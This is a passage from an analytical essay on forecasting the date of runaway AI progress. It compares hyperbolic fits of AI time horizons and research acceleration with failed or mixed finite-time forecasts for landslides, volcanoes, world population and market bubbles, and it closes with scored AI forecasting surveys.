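| 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 31 |
| 2.9 | 9.4 | 23 | 187 |

All the speed-ups in the first column come from METR's assessment. Cotra's tenfold figure is reasonable for the central estimate with a = 0.5, but the published evidence is also consistent with a labour speed-up below twofold or above a hundredfold. The very high values are hard to believe, which is some evidence against a large acceleration occurring together with a small role for labour.

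If AI keeps speeding up researchers, and faster research keeps improving AI, the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because a doubled pace leads to a runaway only if r is above 1 and stays there. The pace could also double with r below 1. In that case, AI's growing share of the work would speed up research for a time, but after full automation the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would slow it again.

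### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions readers might draw from the assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The other is that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought and one of Chan's co-authors, regards the evidence for the first as strong, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised.

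For the second conclusion, Davidson divides the loop into three stages and asks how much the assessment strengthens each.

- **From higher capability to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the index has brought a large increase in labour, so this stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
- **From more labour to more total research effort.** Progress roughly doubled although compute growth did not speed up. Davidson takes this to rule out the view that the slower-growing input holds back everything else, but not a limit that begins to bind later.
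- **From more research effort to higher capability.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so this stage looks slightly stronger too.

Doubting that AI caused the acceleration isn't enough reason to dismiss all three stages of the loop. If AI added little labour, the existing labour must have achieved more than expected, which strengthens the case for the third stage. Whether AI added much labour or little, some part of the loop is stronger than earlier evidence suggested.

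The second stage is the weakest point in the case for a runaway. In Cotra's calculation, more labour always helps, because thought can replace experiments without limit. Real researchers might use a tenfold speed-up to plan better experiments at first, but then have to wait for chips. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in very large training runs, so a company couldn't discover them without more compute. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a runaway in software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

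Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". The AI Futures Project is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their new date is mainly about when research will be automated, which Davidson also expects sooner. Even without an explosion, Davidson thinks full automation would make progress two to three times as fast.

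### Can AI make better use of experiments?

Compute would be less of a limit if AI could learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

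Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score with half the chip time. Higher efficiency has the same effect as a larger K in the feedback model. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. If these results carried over to the experiments AI companies run, better choices could make up for a good deal of missing compute.

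The models' final scores, relative to the experts' scores, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace, even though efficiency accelerated sharply in the same runs. Diminishing returns might explain the difference. A model that matches an expert in half the time can use the other half to improve further, but those extra improvements may be small. A forecaster who put only the efficiency figures on an inverse-rate plot would miss the steady pace of the final scores.

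Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had invented anything. None of the 540 submissions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, had a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the test doesn't show that humans are more original. It also doesn't show whether the trend can continue once models have used up the gains from tuning and combining known methods.

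Real research problems are also less clearly defined. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. TasteVal also supplies the problem, whereas a company has to choose one. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

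### A loop without a known exponent

The feedback model gives a forecaster a reason to include a hyperbola among the candidate curves. METR's assessment strengthens that reason, because AI now appears to be speeding up the research that improves it. But to predict a date from the hyperbola, the forecaster needs its exponent q, which in this model is 1/(a − β).

Even an exact value of r would not determine q, because r is the ratio of a to β and q depends on their difference. With r in the range of 1.2 to 1.9 and a between 0.5 and 1, q can be as low as 2.1 or as high as 12. If S were doubling every six months today, the finite-time date would be 18 months away for a q of 2.1 and almost nine years away for a q of 12.

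These figures are for software efficiency, which forecasters don't usually plot when predicting dangerous capabilities. If time horizons grow as some power p of S, their exponent is p times q. The date when the curve reaches infinity stays the same, but the date of any earlier threshold depends on p. There is no good estimate of p, and it could change as tasks get longer.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better research judgement alone would cause a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, because they assume that the trend on eight small problems applies to AI companies' own research.

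Ord adds that outside the simplest equation, even perfect measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will become infinite. Better estimates of the exponent would still help, but they depend on records that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord suggests requiring them to report generation times as well, especially for training new models. If those times stopped shrinking, a forecaster would know to stop extending their trend to zero.

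## Calculating the date and its error

The feedback model does not specify the exponent, so a forecaster has to estimate the date from measurements, and small measurement errors can cause very large errors in the date. A rate has to be calculated from at least two measurements. A surveyor, for example, records a stake's position on two days and divides the movement by the time between them. If each position is accurate to about 1 mm, the difference between them has a typical error of 1.4 mm. On a slope moving 10 mm a day, that is 14% of the speed when the readings are one day apart and 3% when they are five days apart. A longer gap reduces this error, but it averages the speed over days when the slope was accelerating.

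Extending the line magnifies the error. Write R for the later speed divided by the earlier one. Counting from the second reading, the line through the two inverse rates reaches zero after

time left = time between readings / (R − 1)

If a slope moves at 10 mm a day on day 0 and 20 mm a day on day 10, R is 2 and the slope should fail ten days later, on day 20. If the surveyor misreads the speeds by 10% each, as 9 and 22, the forecast moves to day 17. Readings of 11 and 18 move it to day 26. Reading errors shift the date most when the speed has changed little. If the speed rises only from 10 to 12 mm a day over the same ten days, R is 1.2 and the forecast is 50 more days. Misreading the second speed as 11 doubles that to 100 days, and misreading it as 10 gives no date, because the speed appears not to have changed.

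Time horizons have the same problem. *AGI Progress Journal*, a blog, compared a horizon of 394 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with one of 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 56 days later. The increase is 1.14 doublings, which gives a "local doubling time" of 49 days. In March 2026 METR corrected the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 12 hours, and that change alone lengthens the doubling time to 64 days. The 95% interval that Cotra reported for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, which is shorter than GPT-5.2's horizon, to 66 hours, which would mean a doubling every 17 days.

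### Fitting the speeds instead of their inverses

Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested the standard straight-line calculation on 200 simulated records of movement accelerating towards failure on day 1,000, with a small random error added to the daily rates. The forecasts converged slowly on the true date. Throughout the last third of the record, they were too early in all 200 cases, even when the fit used data right up to the failure.

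The problem comes from inverting the measurement errors, not from Voight's law, which the researchers had used to generate the data. Suppose an instrument can be off by 3 mm a day in either direction. On a slope moving at 10 mm a day, the true inverse rate is 0.100, but readings of 7 and 13 give 0.143 and 0.077, so the low reading causes almost twice as large an error as the high one. At 100 mm a day, the same instrument gives inverse rates between 0.0097 and 0.0103, so the error is very small.

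Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, assumes that every point is equally reliable and that errors are symmetrical, but neither is true of inverse rates. Those from the slow early days scatter widely and are too high on average, which biases the forecast towards an early date. Earthquake counts are also harder to fit because a day without earthquakes has no inverse rate.

The remedy that Bell and colleagues propose is to fit the accelerating curve to the rates themselves:

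rate = (a + b·t)^(−p)

Here p is the exponent 1/(α − 1), and the failure date is −a/b. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of a and b that make the observed rates most probable. The forecaster specifies the error distribution, using a bell curve for movement and a Poisson distribution, which is standard for random counts, for earthquakes.

The researchers then compared the two methods on 1,000 made-up sequences of each kind, with forecasts on days 750, 850 and 950. The straight line gave dates that were too early on average each time. The direct fit had an average error close to zero and a much smaller spread. It also did better on two laboratory tests in which sandstone crept to failure. Before the 1989 eruption of Etna, both methods gave dates that were too early, but the direct fit came much closer. The straight line routinely gave dates that had already passed when the forecast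 was made.

Bell and colleagues supplied the exponent in advance and knew when every sequence had ended. They suggest repeating the fit with many exponents when the right one is unknown, and they call for truly prospective tests.

For AI, it is better to fit each candidate curve to the logarithms of the horizons, giving less weight to the uncertain ones, than to calculate a doubling time for each year and draw a line through the results. It is better still to fit the curve directly to the models' passes and failures on each task, as the 2026 reanalysis of METR's data did.

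### Intervals that close late

To put a range around the improved central date, Bevilacqua and colleagues let the inverse rate vary randomly around its line but tend to return to it, so that about 63% of any disturbance fades within 15 days. Each simulated path reaches zero on a different day, and thousands of paths together give a probability for each possible date. The fullest version of the model also varies the line's slope and height to allow for error in both.

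They tried this on measurements taken before an eruption of Mount St. Helens in 1982, using only the rates recorded up to each forecast:

| Days before the eruption | Central forecast | Range of forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 days late | 2 days early to 381 days late |
| 15 | 30 days late | 5 days early to 116 days late |
| 10 | Correct | About 6 days early to 11 days late |

At 20 days, the model also gave a more than 15% chance that the line would never reach zero. Even these ranges rely on some hindsight, because the researchers took α from the whole record, including the part after each forecast.

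A simpler version, which treated the fitted line as exact and added only the random wandering, did worse. Twenty days before the eruption, its range was far narrower than the full model's and missed the real date, running from 22 to 57 days after it. An AI forecast that fits a single trend line and adds only a band for scatter around it could miss for the same reason.

The formula with R explains much of why the error range narrows as the event approaches. Near the event, the speed has multiplied several times, so R is large and a 10% error in R changes the calculated date little. The range for AI is still wide. R is only 1.9 between the historical doubling time of 210 days and the latest figure of about 110 days, and that change took years.

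### When the exponent is wrong

Calculating the date from a straight line on an inverse-rate plot assumes that q = 1/(α − 1) equals 1. If it doesn't, even perfect measurements give the wrong date. Hao and colleagues report that q usually lies between 0.5 and 1 in laboratory tests on granite and marble, and that it was 1.84 in measurements of ground tilt before one volcanic eruption.

Their remedy uses the drift in the forecast. Each day, the forecaster fits a straight line to only the most recent inverse rates and records the date it gives. If q is not 1, that date shifts at a constant rate. Suppose a slope will fail on day 20 and q is 0.5. The forecast made on day 0 is day 40, and the one made on day 10 is day 30. The predicted date moves one day earlier each day, so it will match the current date on day 20. If q is 2, the forecasts made on those same days are day 10 and day 15. The predicted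 date then moves half a day later each day and also matches the current date on day 20.

On the volcano's data, three versions of this calculation gave dates less than two days apart. But the method needs very clean early measurements. In the researchers' synthetic data, noise of about a thousandth of the early signal made the dates fluctuate significantly when each fit used only a few points. AI time horizons, by comparison, can be wrong by a factor of two. The doubling-time plot removes the need to guess q, so the main difficulty for AI is the noise.

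### Two doubling times and a thirty-year range

The doubling times Greenblatt gave in August 2025 show how much the noise matters. They were 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The formula with R also works for doubling times, and here R is 185/135, or 1.37. With each figure placed in the middle of its year, the line reaches zero 2.7 years after mid-2025, in early 2028. Moving the 2025 point ten weeks earlier, to the middle of the months it covered, changes the date to the summer of 2027.

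Now suppose each doubling time has a typical error of 20%, or 37 and 27 days. The calculation goes as follows:

- The doubling time fell by 50 days in a year. The error in that difference is √(37² + 27²), or about 46 days.
- The true fall could therefore easily be anywhere from 4 to 96 days a year.
- At 96 days a year, 135 days runs out in 1.4 years, in late 2026. At 4 days a year, it takes more than 30 years.

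This is a one-sigma range, which would contain the true value about two-thirds of the time. Letting the 135 days vary as well widens it a little. There is also about a one-in-seven chance that the doubling time was not falling at all. Each doubling time would have to be accurate to about 2% to fix the date to within three months either way.

An error of 20% is realistic. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days in January 2026, and its November estimate is over 20% longer. Greenblatt also thought the 2025 data were consistent with a one-time bump when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by progress close to the historical rate. If so, the line has no meaningful end date.

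The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from Kinniment and colleagues can be used as a third point to test the line only if we know the start and end dates of the period it covers. The mid-year line passes through 110 days at the start of 2026. If the trend was fitted to models from the two years before November 2026, its midpoint would be in late 2025, where the line gives about 115 days, a close match. If it was fitted only to the second half of 2026, the line gives about 75 days, and 110 would be strong evidence against the line.

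### A near threshold and a far one

The date of a capability threshold can be much less uncertain than the finite-time date. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, about the highest that METR's tasks could measure reliably in spring 2026, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. Two possible thresholds are 167 hours, which is a working month, and 200,000 hours, which is about a century of one person's work.

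The working month is 3.4 doublings away, which takes 12 months at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

36·(1 − 0.9^n) months

and the answer is 11 months. The far threshold needs 13.6 doublings. That takes 49 months at a constant pace but only 27 with shrinking doublings. The table adds some other changes, one at a time.

| Assumption | Months to 167 hours | Months to 200,000 hours |
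|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 3.6 months | 12 | 49 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 11 | 27 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 14 | 96 |
| Constant 2.9 months | 10 | 39 |
| Constant 4.3 months | 15 | 59 |
| True starting horizon 8 hours | 16 | 53 |
| True starting horizon 32 hours | 9 | 45 |

The shape of the curve has little effect on the forecast date for a horizon of one working month. An error of a factor of two in today's horizon moves that date by more than three months, while assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last moves it by only one month. For a horizon of a century of work, the same error still moves the date by less than four months, but the choice of curve moves it by years.

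A forecaster concerned with the near threshold should therefore focus on measuring today's models well, but better measurements would do little to improve a forecast for the far threshold.

### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

The AI Futures Project used such a curve in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid, runaway AI progress. Alongside a constant exponential, the project gave substantial weight to growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

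In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), one of the blogger titotal's objections to this model was that the shrinking curve gives nearly the same date wherever it starts. If the 10% curve above starts at a horizon of one minute instead of 16 hours, with the first doubling still taking 3.6 months, it reaches 200,000 hours (about a century of work) in 33 months instead of 27. On a constant exponential, the same change adds almost three years.

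The curve becomes infinite after 36 months from any starting level, so the forecast depends almost entirely on two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10% shrinkage. The group's argument that very long projects need few extra skills is a reason to expect some shrinkage, but not any particular amount.

titotal also found that the curve matched METR's past horizons poorly, and a rough version of that check is easy to do with newer data. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months. Take 3.6 months as the doubling time at the end of that period and run each curve backwards. A constant exponential needs only 27 months for the 7.5 doublings, and the 10% curve needs 43.

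Shrinkage of about 6% per doubling would fit the two readings. It would move the infinite date from 36 months to 60, and the 200,000-hour date from 27 months to 34. But a single change of pace in 2024 could also fit both readings with no shrinkage, so the check casts doubt on 10% without establishing 6%.

The published curve also rose above the data quite early. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put *AI 2027*'s superexponential line at a time horizon of 4 hours, at 80% success, for the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes on the same measure.

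Greenblatt, like the AI Futures Project, thinks doublings in task length get easier once a model has general skills, but expects this to matter mostly for tasks longer than about a month. On that view, it is reasonable to use a constant exponential to estimate when AI will reach tasks of one working month, and uncertainty about the curve mainly affects the date for the far threshold.

### How far METR's choices move a horizon

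Error in the starting horizon matters a great deal for near thresholds. In January 2026, METR reported that the new version of its tasks had lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, starting from that upper bound instead of the central estimate still moves the forecast date more than four months earlier. For Opus 4.6, the upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate, which moves the date almost nine months earlier.

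That March, METR recalculated the horizons in a note, using other reasonable assumptions. The last column below shows each change as a delay, at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on a threshold date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | 3.6 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.2 months later |
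| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.7 months later |
| Errors in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | About 1.9 months later, possibly 0 to 4.8 |
| Capping all task times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | 0.5 to 0.8 months later |

Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard logistic curve implies almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

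METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 among the reasonable ones. The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses the same steepness for every model's curve. Nguyen and Fithian also found it better than the standard fit on 11 of 12 measures. With this alternative, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

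A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Opus 4.6's score drops when METR leaves the public tasks out of its test, and almost all of the drop comes from five tasks on AI research engineering that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the five, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

METR's analyst was least sure about the figures for how long tasks take humans. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR added noise to the task times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that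 the extrapolation is uncertain.

Task-time errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting them also changes the estimate of recent growth. From GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled every 104 days. With the corrected figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 166 days. METR's trend for models since 2023 was a doubling every 131 days, so one uncertain correction to one model can determine whether recent growth appears faster or slower than that trend.

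Estimates from longer trends are much more robust. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in human completion times throughout METR's analysis, the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time stayed within 10% of its original value.

METR calculates each model's error bars separately, although all the models take the same tasks. If the long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every strong model will score too high. To estimate the error in a trend, an analyst should draw a random sample of tasks, recalculate every model's horizon on that sample, refit the trend, and repeat this many times.

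### Combining the curves

Since no single curve has won, a usable forecast has to combine several. A full version would run thousands of simulations, but a small one fits on a sheet of paper. Start again from 16 hours and 3.6 months, and choose three values for each uncertain quantity:

- **Starting horizon:** 8, 16 or 32 hours, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.
- **Doubling time at the start:** 2.9, 3.6 or 4.3 months, with the same probabilities.
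- **Curve:** each doubling 10% shorter (25%), constant (50%), or each doubling 10% longer (25%).

This makes 27 combinations. Each combination has its own crossing date and a weight equal to the product of its three probabilities. With the dates sorted from earliest to latest, the median is the date at which the running total of the weights reaches 50%. Cutting off the earliest and latest 10% of the total weight leaves an 80% interval.

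| Threshold | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 12 months | 9 to 16 months |
| 200,000 hours | 49 months | 27 to 96 months |

The first interval is narrow enough to plan around. The second runs from a little over two years to eight, and its early end depends heavily on the weight given to shrinking doubling times. Hilton would give a superexponential fit about 5%. Greenblatt put 10% to 15% on doubling times shrinking aggressively before models reach 80% success on month-long tasks, and estimated that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would say 35%. Cutting the weight on shrinking doubling times from 25% to 5% in this calculation, and giving the difference to the curve with a constant doubling time, moves the early end from 27 months to 39 but moves the median by less than four months.

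The calculation should include curves that never reach the threshold. If a forecaster assigns more than 10% weight to an S-curve that levels off below the threshold, the 80% interval has no upper end. The forecaster should then report it as "27 months or later" and give the probability that the threshold is never crossed.

Both intervals also refer to hours on METR's tasks. Naam's figures imply that AI will reach the same number of hours on ordinary company work about a year and a half later, a delay longer than the whole wait for AI to reach a working month on METR's tasks.

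The forecaster should repeat the calculation whenever a new model or a new set of tasks appears, and save the earlier results. If the median date keeps moving in one direction, as in Hao's example, the weights on the curves are probably wrong.

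## How forecasts from accelerating growth curves have turned out

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made one of the oldest forecasts from a hyperbola. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them. They calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. On that date, the population was a little over 8 billion.

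### Population growth turned long before the forecast failed

Many models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so it grows faster per head. Writing N for the population, they proposed

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. This is Fukuzono's landslide law with population in place of velocity. The best fit gave k = 0.99, which makes the exponent 2.01, almost exactly the α = 2 that produces a straight inverse-rate plot. The solution is

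N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. On this curve, each doubling takes about half of the time remaining.

The table compares the curve with the dates at which the population reached each billion. The dates come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

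| Year | Actual population (billions) | Curve (billions) | Actual growth | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

For over thirty years the real population was above the curve. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that the curve quickly rose far above the real population, and by the start of 2026 it had reached 205 billion.

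The population growth rate had started falling much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The doubling time implied by the table rose from 34 years to 40 and then 46, whereas on the curve it keeps falling. Someone plotting doubling times could have seen the problem by 1987, while the population itself was still above the curve. A slowdown in the growth of AI time horizons should likewise show up in their doubling time before it shows up in the horizons themselves.

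Population growth stopped accelerating because families became smaller. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. For most of history, more people produced more ideas and more food, which supported more people. That cycle ended when greater wealth no longer led families to have more children.

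The stated error of five and a half years measured how closely the 24 estimates fixed the curve and did not allow for the population leaving it. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This narrowing resembles that of forecasts for a slope about to fail, but here the range narrowed around a date when nothing happened.

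### How serious was the forecast?

The exact day was a joke. Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that the whole forecast was tongue in cheek and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. The aim was to show that growth could not continue and to persuade people to act before the planet's limited resources stopped it.

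The 1960 paper supports much of this. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The paper also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, though without central control.

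But the curve itself was serious. Von Foerster and colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and said they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. The failed date is weak evidence about their judgement, since they hoped people would prevent doomsday. It is still a good test of the method, because the curve matched two millennia of data to within about 7% and gave no sign that growth was about to slow.

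### Later dates for population and output

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population data up to 1998 and added world output and stock-market indices. Their preferred date for both population and output is 2052, give or take ten years, a range that has not yet begun. The date depends heavily on the version of the curve. A simple power law gives 2078 for population, and two American share indices give 2067 and 2068.

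With forty more years of data, the predicted date for population moved about fifty years later, from 2026 to 2078. The two fits used different data and exponents, so the comparison is rough, but the date receded faster than time passed, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their figures. They interpreted the peak as the rounding-off that real systems show near the point where a mathematical curve becomes infinite, and suggested that the world might already have entered the transition to a new regime. This may be right, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove, because almost any history of this century would be compatible with a change that could begin 80 years before the predicted date and take an unspecified form.

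Roodman fitted a model that includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

Roodman rightly does not treat that last number as a real probability. It accounts for random events and error in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman's own checks suggest the model is at least incomplete. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than in almost all the model's simulations from earlier data, and all four readings since 1990 were low relative to its predictions. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing an average of 3.7% a year, while the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026.

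Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the change in family size to explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of the last 150 years, so the acceleration could return. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that AI could restore it by making it possible to once again turn money into researchers. METR examined this loop at Anthropic.

### Dating the end of a market bubble

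Sornette has applied a more elaborate curve to market bubbles, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. Here the finite-time date t_f is the most likely time for the bubble to end, whether in a crash or more gently. The curve for the logarithm of the price, p, is

p = A + B·(t_f − t)^β·[1 + C·cos(ω·ln(t_f − t) + φ)]

The part before the square brackets is the ordinary accelerating curve. The cosine adds waves that come faster and faster as t_f approaches, with ω setting their spacing, φ their position and C their size. The landslide model that Lei and Sornette tested on Preonzo and Veslemannen has waves of the same kind.

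An analyst could also find the date from the timing of these waves' peaks, without measuring the overall acceleration, because each gap between peaks is a fixed fraction of the one before. If peaks come in months 0, 4 and 6, the gaps are four months and two months. The next gaps are one month, half a month and so on, so the peaks converge on month 8.

Getting this extra information requires adjusting three more constants, for a total of seven. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that an extra degree of freedom will improve the fit to any data. They also found that even the simpler curve could fit population and market data almost equally well with many different dates. Prices rise and fall anyway, so an analyst can easily find a few waves that seem to speed up.

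The economist James Feigenbaum tested this on the best-known example, the American crash of October 1987. In a 2001 analysis of daily changes in the S&P 500 share index, the waves were not statistically significant without data from the last year before the crash, which seriously limits their use as an early warning.

Forecasts have had mixed results. On 10 July 2009, Sornette's group published a forecast that the bubble in Shanghai shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The market peaked on 4 August, about a week later than forecast, and lost over a fifth of its value by the end of the month. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a related curve to forecast a severe fall in American shares lasting until the first half of 2004, but the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and correct forecasts of when a bubble will end attract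 more attention than incorrect ones.

### AI forecasters who expected too little

AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, although some early finite-time forecasts, such as those on LessWrong, gave dates that have already passed. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

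Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
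| Work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

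Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. Todd had also treated benchmark points as equal steps, although going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. Those two steps are almost the same size under the S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's index. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

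Both corrections can be made without assuming hyperbolic growth. A steady exponential at the recent pace, on a suitable scale, would have removed much of the error. Todd adds, however, that the forecasts gave too little weight to further acceleration.

The scoring is also selective. It covers a period when progress sped up, and the biggest misses are in mathematics and programming, the fields where computers can most easily check answers. Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and so far it has not. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

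### A survey that did better

Epoch AI reviewed another set of forecasts, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were much closer:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
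| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Part of this success may come from results that the organisers added to the survey some weeks after it opened. These included results such as those of OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to about 72%. The respondents were also unusual, because the organisers recruited them mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this soonest did no better on the questions than the others.

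Four of the survey's questions were about capability thresholds. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during the year. OpenAI then dropped one area, persuasion, from its framework, which left three questions with an answer:

| Area | Change | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
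| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

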